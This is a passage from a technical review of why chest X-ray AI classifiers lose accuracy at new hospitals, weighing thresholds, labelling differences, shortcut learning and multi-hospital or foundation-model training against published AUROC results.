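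*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2026, rates the strength of the evidence on standalone AI for chest X-rays as low. Most of the newer studies also compare tools with radiologists at only one site. To tell whether a model has become less accurate or the test set is harder, researchers need to know how the gap between the model and radiologists changes from the training hospital to a new one.

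### What it takes to reset a threshold

If thresholds are the main problem, fixing them takes less work than collecting new training data. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting them on a local sample before use. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tried this at a university hospital in Munich with an AI system that had default thresholds set by its maker.

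They measured how sensitivity changed with the threshold on 563 X-rays of emergency patients, which were chosen to include many findings and had been read by six radiologists and trainees. They then ran the system on 15,786 routine X-rays to see how many alerts each threshold would produce. They lowered the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point. Another radiologist read 200 random inpatient and 200 random outpatient X-rays to check the results.

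For pleural effusion in outpatients, the threshold fell from 0.145 to 0.009. Sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, and specificity fell from 98.0% to 69.3%. Among the 200 outpatients in the check, the system found 19 more of the 47 effusions and raised 44 more false alarms. The share of all outpatient X-rays with an effusion alert rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed effusion is than a false alarm, which can't be determined from the AUROC or the network.

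For nodules in inpatients, the best change was instead to raise the threshold from 0.089 to 0.186, which increased specificity from 68.3% to 82.0% while sensitivity stayed at 90.9%.

In the Munich results, the system found 76.3% of effusions in inpatients at the default threshold but only 46.8% in outpatients, perhaps because inpatients tend to have larger effusions. This difference within one hospital is also a problem for the method, which assumes that the sensitivity measured on the emergency patients holds on the wards. A hospital might need to reset its thresholds separately for each kind of patient.

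Resetting thresholds also requires labelled local images, and many of them for rare findings. The 200 random outpatient X-rays in Munich included five with a pneumothorax, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 45% to 100%. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 positive images. If a finding is as rare as edema was at the NIH, radiologists would have to read more than 6,000 random X-rays to find that many. Using the written reports to pick out likely cases saves work but tends to miss cases that the reports don't mention.

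The new threshold also depends on whose labels the hospital uses to set it. A hospital that set the threshold to match the Cambridge consultant who marked cardiomegaly more often would get about seven times as many positive calls as one that matched the other consultant, even though neither had made a technical error.

Some hospitals can't reset the threshold. Rafferty and Rajan left their thresholds unchanged when they tested networks on other datasets because, they argue, models can rarely be recalibrated when they move between institutions. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) had only the system's yes-or-no answers at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. Across four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, sensitivity for pleural effusion ranged from 69% to 91% and specificity from 81% to 95%. Without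 the underlying scores, Basar and colleagues could not tell whether the system's ability to rank X-rays differed between hospitals or only the best threshold did.

### Specificity after every threshold is reset

If the thresholds were the only problem, resetting them at each hospital should eliminate the performance gap between hospitals. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this prediction in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, which evaluates ten published models on 12 datasets from six countries. Seven of the datasets were public, including CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The other five came from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany, and none of the models had been trained on their images.

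For nine of the ten models, Xu and colleagues used each dataset's own labels to set a threshold for each finding that gave 95% sensitivity, then measured specificity. No threshold had to carry over from another hospital. The tenth model outputs only yes or no, so they assessed it separately.

Most models still had lower specificity on the hospital datasets than on the public ones. The difference was 0.13 for MAVL and 0.09 for MedKLIP, both trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports, and 0.15 for a DenseNet trained on several public datasets. These are large losses, because the best models had a specificity of only 0.42 to 0.43 on the public data. The public datasets include the collections these three models were trained on, so the comparison is partly between in-domain and out-of-domain tests.

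This counts strongly against the claim that only thresholds need resetting. With sensitivity fixed at 95% on each dataset, specificity depends only on how the model ranks that dataset's patients. Earlier results also count against the claim. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, predictions of infiltration carried over badly even with the best possible thresholds. No threshold could make the COVIDx classifier work at other institutions, because its ranking of patients failed there.

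Thresholds and harder cases together could still explain the gap, which would support a weaker version of the view. Xu and colleagues had no radiologists read the images for comparison, so the hospital datasets may have been harder. The patients did differ, with pleural effusion present on 57% of the images in one German dataset and on 3% to 5% of those in three of the public ones. The datasets also don't cover the same findings, so the public and hospital averages are for somewhat different tasks.

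Labelling errors could also have produced some of the gap, because they can greatly reduce the measured specificity at 95% sensitivity. Suppose a network ranks every truly sick patient above every healthy one, but 10% of the positive labels in the test set belong to healthy patients. To reach 95% sensitivity, the threshold must be low enough to flag half of these mislabelled patients. The network then also flags about half of the other healthy patients, so specificity is only about 50%, even though the AUROC is still 0.95. The hospital labels in this study came from written reports at some sites and from radiologists who saw both image and report at others, so a modest difference in label quality could look like a large loss of specificity.

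## Does accuracy still fall when the labels are held fixed?

Testing a classifier at a second hospital usually changes both the images, which come from different scanners and patients, and the labels, which come from a different program or different radiologists. To measure the effect of changing the hospital alone, researchers have to keep the labelling source the same. Few studies come close to this, and two that do report AUROCs about 0.2 apart for the same move from Stanford to Boston.

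### Two changes, four tests

Let A(h, l) be a network's AUROC on images from hospital h with labels from source l, where 0 stands for the hospital or labelling source of the training data and 1 for a new one. The in-domain score is A(0,0), and the usual external score is A(1,1). A(1,0) is the score at the new hospital with the old labelling source, and A(0,1) is the score at the old hospital with the new one. The total drop splits into a hospital part and a label part:

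A(0,0) − A(1,1) = [A(0,0) − A(1,0)] + [A(1,0) − A(1,1)]

This split changes the hospital first. Changing the labels first is just as legitimate:

A(0,0) − A(1,1) = [A(0,1) − A(1,1)] + [A(0,0) − A(0,1)]

The total is the same, but the hospital part (the first bracket in each line) can differ because it now compares the hospitals using the new labels.

Fytas and colleagues tested how well a network trained on Boston's MIMIC-CXR images detected atelectasis in their Boston and Cambridge sets. Radiologists from Cambridge had labelled the images and the reports in both sets, so the hospitals can be compared using the same kind of label. Each figure for report labels in the table is the average of two AUROCs.

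| AUROC for atelectasis | Labels from reports | Labels from images |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in Boston | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Tested in Cambridge | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The score drops by 0.04 from the top left to the bottom right. Changing the hospital first gives a hospital part of 0.03 and a label part of 0.01. Changing the labels first gives a hospital part of 0.06 and a label part of −0.02, because the network scored slightly higher in Boston with the image labels. Averaging the two orders, a common compromise, gives 0.045 for the hospital and −0.005 for the labels.

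The example is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than as a measurement. The network was weak at this task, and the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.03 to 0.06 on either side of each score. For a second network, trained on the same images with another program's labels, the part of the drop attributed to the hospital is about zero or 0.03, depending on the order of the calculation. The labels in the report column also weren't made in quite the same way as the training labels, because people read these reports and a program read the training reports.

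Changing how the images are labeled can also raise measured accuracy a lot. Ten other models were fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR's report-derived labels, yet for atelectasis on the Boston images they scored only 0.62 to 0.66 against labels from the reports, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 against labels from the images. A study that uses report labels at the training hospital and a radiologist panel at a new one could therefore find no drop, or even a rise like the one from the NIH to Hanoi, even though the move made the network less accurate.

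### Seven networks and four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan ran a much larger set of cross-tests, including two hospitals with the same labelling program. They trained seven networks (ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNeXt101, DenseNet161, ConvNeXt-S, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNetV2-S) on each of CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and tested all 28 trained models on held-out images from all four datasets. They used only PA views and six labels: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia, pneumothorax, "lung cancer" (covering nodules, masses and other lesions) and "no finding".

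The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six labels and seven networks, with the lowest and highest single-network values in brackets. In-domain tests are in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** (0.74–0.85) | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) | 0.55 (0.48–0.61) | 0.70 (0.54–0.88) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 (0.50–0.58) | **0.86** (0.76–0.89) | 0.56 (0.48–0.74) | 0.67 (0.49–0.86) |
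| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 (0.48–0.54) | 0.62 (0.51–0.69) | **0.90** (0.87–0.92) | 0.82 (0.72–0.90) |
| PadChest | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.55 (0.48–0.68) | 0.81 (0.81–0.83) | **0.94** (0.92–0.94) |

The average is 0.88 in-domain and 0.63 elsewhere. Of the 84 external scores, 32 are within 0.05 of chance and 12 are below 0.5.

Differences in labelling don't explain which transfers failed. The CheXpert program labelled both the Stanford and the Boston images, yet networks trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's averaged only 0.63 and 0.52. Networks transferred between the NIH and Alicante datasets averaged 0.82 and 0.81, even though those datasets come from different countries, with reports in different languages and different labelling methods. At face value, the change of hospital alone lowered the average score by 0.18 from Stanford to Boston and by 0.33 from Boston to Stanford.

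These numbers may be unreliable. Of the networks trained in Boston, ResNet101 and its close relative ResNeXt101 did about equally well there (0.87 and 0.88), but in Alicante they scored 0.86 and 0.49. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed for all runs, so it is unclear whether the architecture or chance caused the difference. The pneumothorax results add noise, because PadChest contributed only 48 images with a pneumothorax, about five of them in the test set, and the condition counts for a sixth of the average. But even if the AUROC for pneumothorax went from 1 to 0, the average would change by only 0.17, less than half the gap between the two networks.

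### AUPRC and fixed thresholds

The AUPRC ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 in-domain and was below 0.3 in 63 of the 84 external tests. It fell further than the AUROC because its chance level is lower. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which averages about 0.17 here. When ResNet50 was trained on NIH data and tested on Stanford data, both measures fell close to chance, the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.54 and the AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.18. Rafferty and Rajan infer from the larger fall in AUPRC that the change of dataset harmed calibration more than ranking, but the AUPRC can't show this because, like the AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

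(The 0.17 is one sixth. In three of the four datasets, the counts for the six labels add up exactly to the number of images, so nearly every image seems to have just one label. The paper, however, describes keeping all the findings that occur together.)

For the yes-or-no results, Rafferty and Rajan kept the threshold that gave each label its best F1 score on validation images from the training hospital. Their text gives a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999 for ResNet50 when it was trained on NIH images and tested on Boston images. Their results table reverses the two numbers, and the table must be right, because the paper elsewhere describes high sensitivity and low specificity as the general pattern.

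This network marked almost every finding as present on almost every image. Its F1 score of 0.286 is what a program would get by answering yes to all six labels on every image. If each image has one true label, that program's precision is 1/6 and its sensitivity is 1, so its F1 is 2 × (1/6)/(7/6) = 2/7. Results on the other external tests were similar but less extreme, with sensitivity generally above 0.85 and specificity below 0.45.

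In some of these tests, the only problem was the threshold. ResNet101 trained at the NIH had an AUROC of 0.90 in Alicante but a specificity of 0.09, which a new threshold would have fixed. Networks with an AUROC near 0.5 would perform poorly at any threshold. A badly set threshold can also cause missed findings instead of false alarms. The NIH-trained networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested on images from Stanford missed nearly every edema.

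### From the NIH to Stanford: 0.51 or 0.82?

Those networks still ranked Stanford's patients well, with average AUROCs of at least 0.80. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained networks averaged 0.51 there, and their DenseNet scored 0.52, but the two studies differ in many ways.

| | Rafferty and Rajan | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the NIH | 0.87–0.92 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| AUROC at Stanford | 0.48–0.54 | 0.80 and 0.82 |
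| Stanford labels | CheXpert program reading reports | Panels of three or five radiologists |
| Views | PA only | PA and AP |
| Labels compared | Five findings and "no finding" | The same five findings and three others |
| NIH training images | About 25,000 | 76,491 |
| Rare findings | Removed images from common classes before splitting the data | Kept all images and gave positives up to eight times the weight in training |
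| Altered copies of training images | None listed | Flips, rotations, zooms, shifts, changes in brightness and contrast |

The Stanford labels are the obvious suspect, but they would have to be almost meaningless to cause such a gap. Suppose a network has an AUROC of A against the truth. A share α of the images labelled positive are really negative, a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are unrelated to the scores. When both labels in a pair are right, the network orders the pair correctly with probability A. When both are wrong, it appears to do so with probability 1 − A. When one is wrong, the two images are really of the same kind and the chance is ½. Adding these up gives

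measured AUROC = ½ + (A − ½)(1 − α − β).

If half the positive labels were wrong, about the share that Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists rejected in CheXpert, a true AUROC of 0.82 would be measured as 0.66. For it to be measured as 0.51, the fraction of positive labels that are wrong and the fraction of negative labels that are wrong would have to add up to 0.97. The labels can't be that bad, because the networks trained at Stanford predicted them with an average AUROC of 0.81.

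The choice of findings doesn't explain it either. If the five shared findings had an average AUROC of 0.82, the average over all six labels would be at least 0.68, even if the AUROC for "no finding" were 0. Rafferty and Rajan should also have had an advantage because they compared PA images with PA images, whereas Chapagai and colleagues trained on mostly PA images and tested on Stanford images, of which 84% of those with a known view were AP.

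The rebalancing may have inflated the in-domain scores. Rafferty and Rajan used one-sided selection, which shrinks common classes by dropping images that are redundant or that closely resemble images from a rarer class. Because they did this before splitting the data, the test sets also lost many ambiguous images. If the remaining healthy images are those that look least like the sick ones in that dataset, a network could even learn this difference as a shortcut, though it may not exist in other datasets. But they filtered all four datasets, and the NIH networks still averaged 0.82 in Alicante. That result is also evidence against poor training as the cause of the drop, since these networks had clearly learned some signs of disease.

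The remaining explanation is something about the Stanford images as this experiment used them. Networks from all three other hospitals did badly on them, with averages of 0.51 to 0.59, while networks trained on them did well. A difference in how the image files were scaled could produce this pattern. Chapagai and colleagues converted every image to the same greyscale format and size, but nobody has tested whether that matters here. Running each study's NIH-trained networks on the other's Stanford images would be a simple check. Until someone does this, the near-chance scores are weak evidence of how much accuracy generally falls when classifiers trained elsewhere are used at Stanford.

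### From Stanford to Boston with one labelling program

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, reported much better results for the move from Stanford to Boston. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on 191,027 frontal CheXpert images to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and tested them on the official MIMIC-CXR test set. The CheXpert program labeled both the training images and the Boston test images. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

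| Finding and network | Stanford, 202 images | Boston, 1,702 to 1,816 images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ResNet-50 | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) | 0.078 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) | 0.125 |
| Effusion, ResNet-50 | 0.932 (0.897–0.963) | 0.855 (0.837–0.873) | 0.077 |
| Effusion, DenseNet-121 | 0.926 (0.889–0.959) | 0.853 (0.835–0.871) | 0.073 |

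In three of the four rows the intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain those falls. The Boston scores are far above the 0.56 to 0.70 that Rafferty and Rajan's networks got for the same move, although those lower scores are averages that include harder findings such as pneumonia.

The falls don't measure the hospital part, however. The 202 Stanford images come from CheXpert's validation set, which three radiologists labelled from the images. The Stanford test therefore has the old hospital and new labels, and the Boston test has a new hospital and the old labelling program. In the notation above, the study compares A(0,1) with A(1,0), two opposite corners of the table:

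A(0,1) − A(1,0) = [A(0,0) − A(1,0)] − [A(0,0) − A(0,1)]

The fall in accuracy equals the part due to the hospital minus the part due to the labels. If networks score higher against radiologists' labels than against the program's, the label part is negative, so the fall is larger than the effect of the hospital.

Label errors could be large enough to explain the whole fall in the effusion score. By the formula for mislabelled images, ResNet-50's score would fall from 0.932 to 0.855 if α + β were about 0.18 in Boston. When Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 20 effusion labels from MIMIC-CXR, one rejected 30% of them and the other 45%. The formula would give an even bigger fall at these rates, though real errors probably involve borderline images, which lower the AUROC less than random errors do. But switching between image and report labels in Cambridge changed the average effusion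 score by only 0.01 to 0.03. If Stanford is similar, most of the fall for effusion would be due to the hospital. Overall, the data are consistent with the hospital causing anywhere from almost none of the fall to almost all of it.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues also used the same 202 images to pick the best version of each network, which tends to inflate the Stanford scores. They dropped Boston images with uncertain labels, which probably inflates the Boston scores. The patients differed too, since 1,686 of the 1,835 Boston images had a positive label for something other than pneumothorax. The networks weren't clearly more accurate on the other 149 images, but only 20 of those show a pneumothorax.

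### Did the better network become the worse one?

The intervals don't support another conclusion that Zhang, Lam and colleagues draw, that the best network in-domain was not the best elsewhere. They base it on pneumothorax, for which DenseNet-121 led at Stanford and ResNet-50 led in Boston, but the Stanford intervals overlap almost completely. Chapagai and colleagues counted 16 pneumothoraces in the 720 frontal images from CheXpert's validation and test sets, so the 202 validation images contain at most 16. Moving one of these from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by at least 0.06, about three times DenseNet's lead of 0.021.

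In Boston, ResNet led by 0.026, and the two networks' intervals overlap by more than half their width. Because both networks scored the same images, a paired test might find a real difference there that comparing separate intervals misses. The ranking reverses between the hospitals only if there is a real difference at both.

The study explains the reversal with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each network. DenseNet concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections of pneumothorax in Boston, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. Doctors at Stanford often insert central lines on the right, and inserting them can cause a pneumothorax, so the network may have learned to expect one there. This possible shortcut is worth following up, but the reversal may not have happened, and heatmaps are poor evidence about errors. In Chapagai and colleagues'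 much larger test, the heatmaps for false alarms usually looked as anatomically plausible as those for correct detections.

### The published numbers side by side

| | Same labelling source as in training | Different labelling source |
|---|---|---|
| **Training hospital** | 0.74–0.89, six labels, Stanford and Boston (Rafferty and Rajan) | 0.91–0.94, two findings, Stanford (Zhang, Lam and colleagues). *Thin: 202 images* |
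| **New hospital** | 0.50–0.70, six labels, between Stanford and Boston (Rafferty and Rajan); 0.81–0.86, two findings, Stanford to Boston (Zhang, Lam and colleagues). *Thin: one pair of hospitals and conflicting results* | 0.80–0.82, eight findings, NIH to Stanford; 0.89, ten findings, NIH to Hanoi (Chapagai and colleagues) |

Subtracting one cell from another would be a mistake because they differ in findings, networks and patients. The most important cell, a new hospital with the original labelling source, is based on one pair of hospitals. Cohen and colleagues also tested models on this pair in 2020, using the CheXpert program's labels for the Boston images, but drew their conclusions from all their datasets combined.

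Even this cell doesn't hold the labelling fully fixed, because different radiologists wrote the reports that the shared program read. The choice of program probably matters less than the reports do. Cohen and colleagues compared the two programs that had labelled the Boston reports and found that, for any finding, they disagreed on at most 0.6% of clear positive and negative labels, or 2.6% including uncertain and blank labels. If Boston's radiologists mention small effusions that Stanford's would leave out, the labels will differ even if the program reads every report consistently.

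### Dividing up a drop by calculation

Statisticians have methods for dividing up a drop when nobody has run all four tests. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces the idea to a method from economics, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which splits a gap between two groups, such as a pay gap, into two parts. One part arises because the groups have different characteristics, and the other because the same characteristics lead to different outcomes.

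For a classifier, let R₀(x) be the average loss on images like x with the old hospital's labels, and R₁(x) the same with the new hospital's. If E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two hospitals' images, then

E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E₁[R₁ − R₀].

The first part reflects the change in images (covariate shift), and the second reflects the change in labels for a given image. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split to look for groups of patients in which either part is especially large, since an average can hide them. The formula changes the images first, so it has the same ordering problem as the two-by-two table.

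Two methods avoid this problem. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares R₀ and R₁ only on a shared distribution of cases that occur in both places. The loss then changes in three steps: from the old cases to the shared ones, from the old labels to the new, and from the shared cases to the new ones. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages each change's effect over every possible order of changes. The result is called a Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among players. With only two changes, it is the average of the results from the two orders used above for atelectasis.

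Zhang, Singh and colleagues estimate the result of a test that nobody has run by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. They train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, then weight each old case by the odds that it came from the new source. This requires every kind of new case to occur among the old ones too, which is a problem for chest X-rays because networks can identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly. If the classifier gives an image a 99.9% probability of coming from the old hospital, the image gets a weight of about 0.001, so a few unusual images with much larger weights determine the result. Matching patients on age, ward and view instead would avoid this, but any effect of the scanner would then count as a change in the labels.

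Even a perfect calculation wouldn't isolate the effect of labelling, because a change in prevalence also changes the probability of a label for a given image. In the pneumonia example, that probability fell from 50% to 8% although the labelling didn't change. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example in which two different causes produce exactly the same loss of accuracy, and conclude that the analyst has to know how the data came about. The tool that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images sorts shifts into prevalence, covariate and mixed, with no category for changed labels. The formulas also don't apply directly to AUROC, because they split an average loss per image and AUROC is defined on pairs of images.

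### An experiment that would settle it

The missing tests for the move from Stanford to Boston would take little work. Zhang, Lam and colleagues could hold back some of their 191,027 training images, which the program labelled, and test on those. The difference between those scores and their Boston scores would show the effect of changing hospitals while keeping the same labelling program. The remaining test could use the Boston images that Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label, although different radiologists labelled the Stanford images.

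A conclusive experiment would need the same people to label both hospitals' images. One panel would read X-rays from both hospitals in random order, without knowing where each came from. A second group would label the reports from both, with the hospitals' names removed. The researchers would prepare all images in the same way, train several networks at each hospital with different random seeds, and test every network on both hospitals' images against both sets of labels. Other radiologists, whose readings don't contribute to the labels, could also read the images to show whether one hospital's are harder.

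The experiment would need about 500 positive images of each finding at each hospital to measure the difference in AUROC between two hospitals to within 0.03, assuming an AUROC near 0.85. Comparing labelling sources would take fewer images, because it uses the same images twice. Effusion and consolidation would be good findings to start with, since image and report labels agree fairly well for effusion but badly for consolidation.

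## Do more training hospitals or fewer shortcuts close the gap?

Nobody has run that experiment, but attempts to close the gap test the explanations indirectly, because each explanation implies a different remedy.

If networks lose accuracy because they rely on shortcuts, removing the shortcuts should raise the AUROC at a new hospital and leave the in-domain score unchanged or lower. Training at several hospitals should also help, because a cue that correlates with disease at one hospital often doesn't at another. If differences in labeling cause the loss, neither remedy should help much. A network trained on labels from five hospitals learns a mix of their labeling habits, and a sixth hospital labels differently, so only training on the sixth hospital's labels would raise the score there. If only the thresholds are wrong, neither remedy should change the AUROC, and the hospital only needs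 to reset the thresholds.

The most useful evidence is therefore the AUROC at a hospital that supplied no training images. Surprisingly few papers report it.

### Has the network seen the hospital before?

Cohen and colleagues trained a network on all their datasets combined, and it beat almost every network trained on a single dataset. The exception was pneumonia on the NIH images. However, the combined training data included images from the test hospitals, which gave this network an advantage on every test and makes the result weaker evidence for pooling.

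To remove that advantage, they ran a leave-one-dataset-out test. For each dataset, they trained one network on that dataset alone, one on all the others and one on all of them together, then compared the average AUROC over all findings. They conclude that the network trained on all the datasets scored highest because it had seen images from the test hospital, and that its lead "does not reflect true generalization performance".

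Some notation shows what this settles. At a given hospital, let S be the AUROC of a network trained at one other hospital, M that of a network trained at many other hospitals, and M⁺ the AUROC once the hospital's own images join the training data. Then

M⁺ − S = (M⁺ − M) + (M − S).

The first bracket is the benefit of training on the test hospital, and the second is the benefit of training on more hospitals. Comparing a pooled network with single-hospital networks gives only their sum. Cohen and colleagues' test shows that training on the test hospital explains the pooled network's success, but it doesn't show that adding hospitals has no benefit. Zech and colleagues' two-hospital network did score higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, though on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

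### When a second hospital makes things worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding training data from another hospital often makes a network perform worse, even on images from the added hospital. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on one of four datasets (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest), added a second, and tested both versions on held-out images from the two hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of datasets and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

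They measured *worst-group accuracy* by dividing the test images into four groups (with and without the finding, at each hospital), calculating the share of correct answers in each, and taking the lowest. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they cut the pooled training set to the size of the original one, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

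Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to the hospital shortcut. If disease is more common at hospital A than at B, a network that uses the hospital as a cue becomes more accurate on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, but less accurate on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. The harm also tended to be greater when disease was less common at the added hospital.

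To fix this, they discarded negative images from the hospital with the lower prevalence until prevalence matched at both. This improved the pooled network in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt performance, but only 33 of those networks then beat the one trained at a single hospital. Balancing also undid some of the benefit in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

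The shortcut is probably real, but worst-group accuracy may exaggerate its harm. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia, below the 0.5 that a coin flip would score in every group. Networks trained on rare findings seldom give a probability above 0.5, so they miss most of the sick patients at the usual threshold.

Suppose a finding affects 20% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B, and a particular image from B is 20 times as likely to come from a patient with the finding as from one without it. A network trained only at A puts the odds of the finding at 20 × 1/4 = 5, a probability of 83%. A network trained at both hospitals can recognise that the image is from B and use B's lower prevalence, which gives odds of 20 × 2/98 and a probability of 29%. The second probability is correct, but if the patient has the finding and the threshold is 50%, the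 second network misses a case that the first one caught. The second network may still rank B's patients in the same order as the first, in which case a lower threshold at B would recover the lost cases.

Compton and colleagues chose to measure accuracy because AUROC can hide differences in a network's performance between two sites. Their result is a good reason to be cautious about using one threshold at every hospital. It doesn't show that pooling makes networks worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Both test hospitals had also supplied training data, so the result doesn't measure performance at new hospitals.

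In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a DenseNet-121 trained on 28,673 X-rays from one institution with another trained on the same X-rays plus 179,919 from a second hospital's dataset, CheXpert. They tested both models on PadChest images and on NIH images that Google's radiologists had relabelled. The extra data raised the AUROC for masses in PadChest from 0.55 to 0.59 but lowered it for nodules from 0.66 to 0.55. The average AUROC across all 12 external tests fell by 0.01.

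At the original institution, the larger training set lowered the scores for exactly four findings: mass, nodule, tuberculosis and aortic calcification. These are the four findings on Luo and colleagues' list that have no label of their own in CheXpert. The missing labels are a simpler explanation for the drop than the one Luo and colleagues give, which is that more data doesn't always help. For the five findings that both datasets label, the extra data changed the external AUROC by an average of zero, which is disappointing for a sixfold increase in training images but not harmful.

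### Foundation models trained on many datasets

Foundation models take pooling much further. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, provide a useful comparison in Alicante, because some of their models had trained on PadChest and others hadn't. The table gives the AUROCs for six findings. (The last row belongs to a method described further on.)

| Model and training data | Trained on PadChest? | Cardiomegaly | Edema | Effusion | Pneumonia | Hernia | Mass | Average |
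|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH only | No | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet, four public datasets | Yes | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| ELIXR-B, Boston and private data from India and Illinois | No | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ark+, six public datasets | No | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
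| DenseNet, NIH and synthetic images | No | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ark+ was trained without any images from Alicante, yet it outscored the network trained there on four of the six findings and tied with it on a fifth. Its average score was 0.10 higher than that of the network trained only at the NIH. This is the best sign so far that the second bracket, M − S, can be large.

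However, Ark+ differs from the NIH network in more than its training data. It is a transformer that takes images 1,024 pixels wide, while the DenseNets shrink them to 224, which blurs small findings. About a third of its lead comes from pneumonia, and Cohen and colleagues had found that networks trained on the NIH's pneumonia label do badly elsewhere. Training on other hospitals' labels may simply have fixed that weakness. ELIXR-B uses images of the same size as Ark+ and was trained on some 650,000 private X-rays, but it did worse on hernias than the NIH network, so scale and resolution are clearly not enough.

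In a harder test, *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, October 2026) adapted six foundation models and two ordinary networks to adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR, then tested them on children's X-rays from PediCXR. It adapted each model in three ways: training only a final classification layer, training that layer and the last block of the network, or training the whole network. The table shows the average AUROC over five labels for some of the models.

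| Model | First trained on | Children, final layer | Children, last block | Children, everything | Adults, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday photographs | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
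| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Every model scored at least 0.10 lower on the children than on the adults. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 allow the clearest comparison because they have the same architecture and size. RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, scored higher than DINOv2 on the children, by 0.22 when only the final layer was trainable and by 0.08 when all layers were. Pretraining on chest X-rays therefore helps a good deal, but even RAD-DINO scored 0.14 lower on children than on adults.

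The two datasets differ in how they were labelled as well as in patient age. Inácio and colleagues counted a finding in an adult as present if any of three radiologists had marked it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. The label "Other diseases" also covers different illnesses in each dataset. VinDr-CXR has six labels for the whole image and PediCXR has 15, so an illness that counts as "other" in an adult may have its own label in a child. Some of the loss is therefore probably concept shift, which no amount of pretraining on images could prevent.

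### Training on marked regions

The most direct way to stop a network from using the corner of an image is to show it where the disease is. Luo and colleagues trained a second network, CheXDet, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around every lesion in the 28,673 training images. CheXDet proposes regions that might contain a lesion and scores each region for each disease. The image's score for a disease is the highest score among its regions. During training, a region far from any lesion counts as a negative example even if the patient is ill, so the network isn't rewarded for relying on a marker or cable outside the boxes.

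The comparison network, CheXNet, trained on the same images but learned only which diseases each one showed. The two networks did equally well at the original institution when trained on at least 40% of the training data. CheXDet did better at hospitals that had supplied no data.

| Finding | Test images | CheXNet | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Alicante | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Fracture | NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 |
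| Nodule | Alicante | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Nodule or mass | NIH | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | Alicante | 0.79 | 0.83 |
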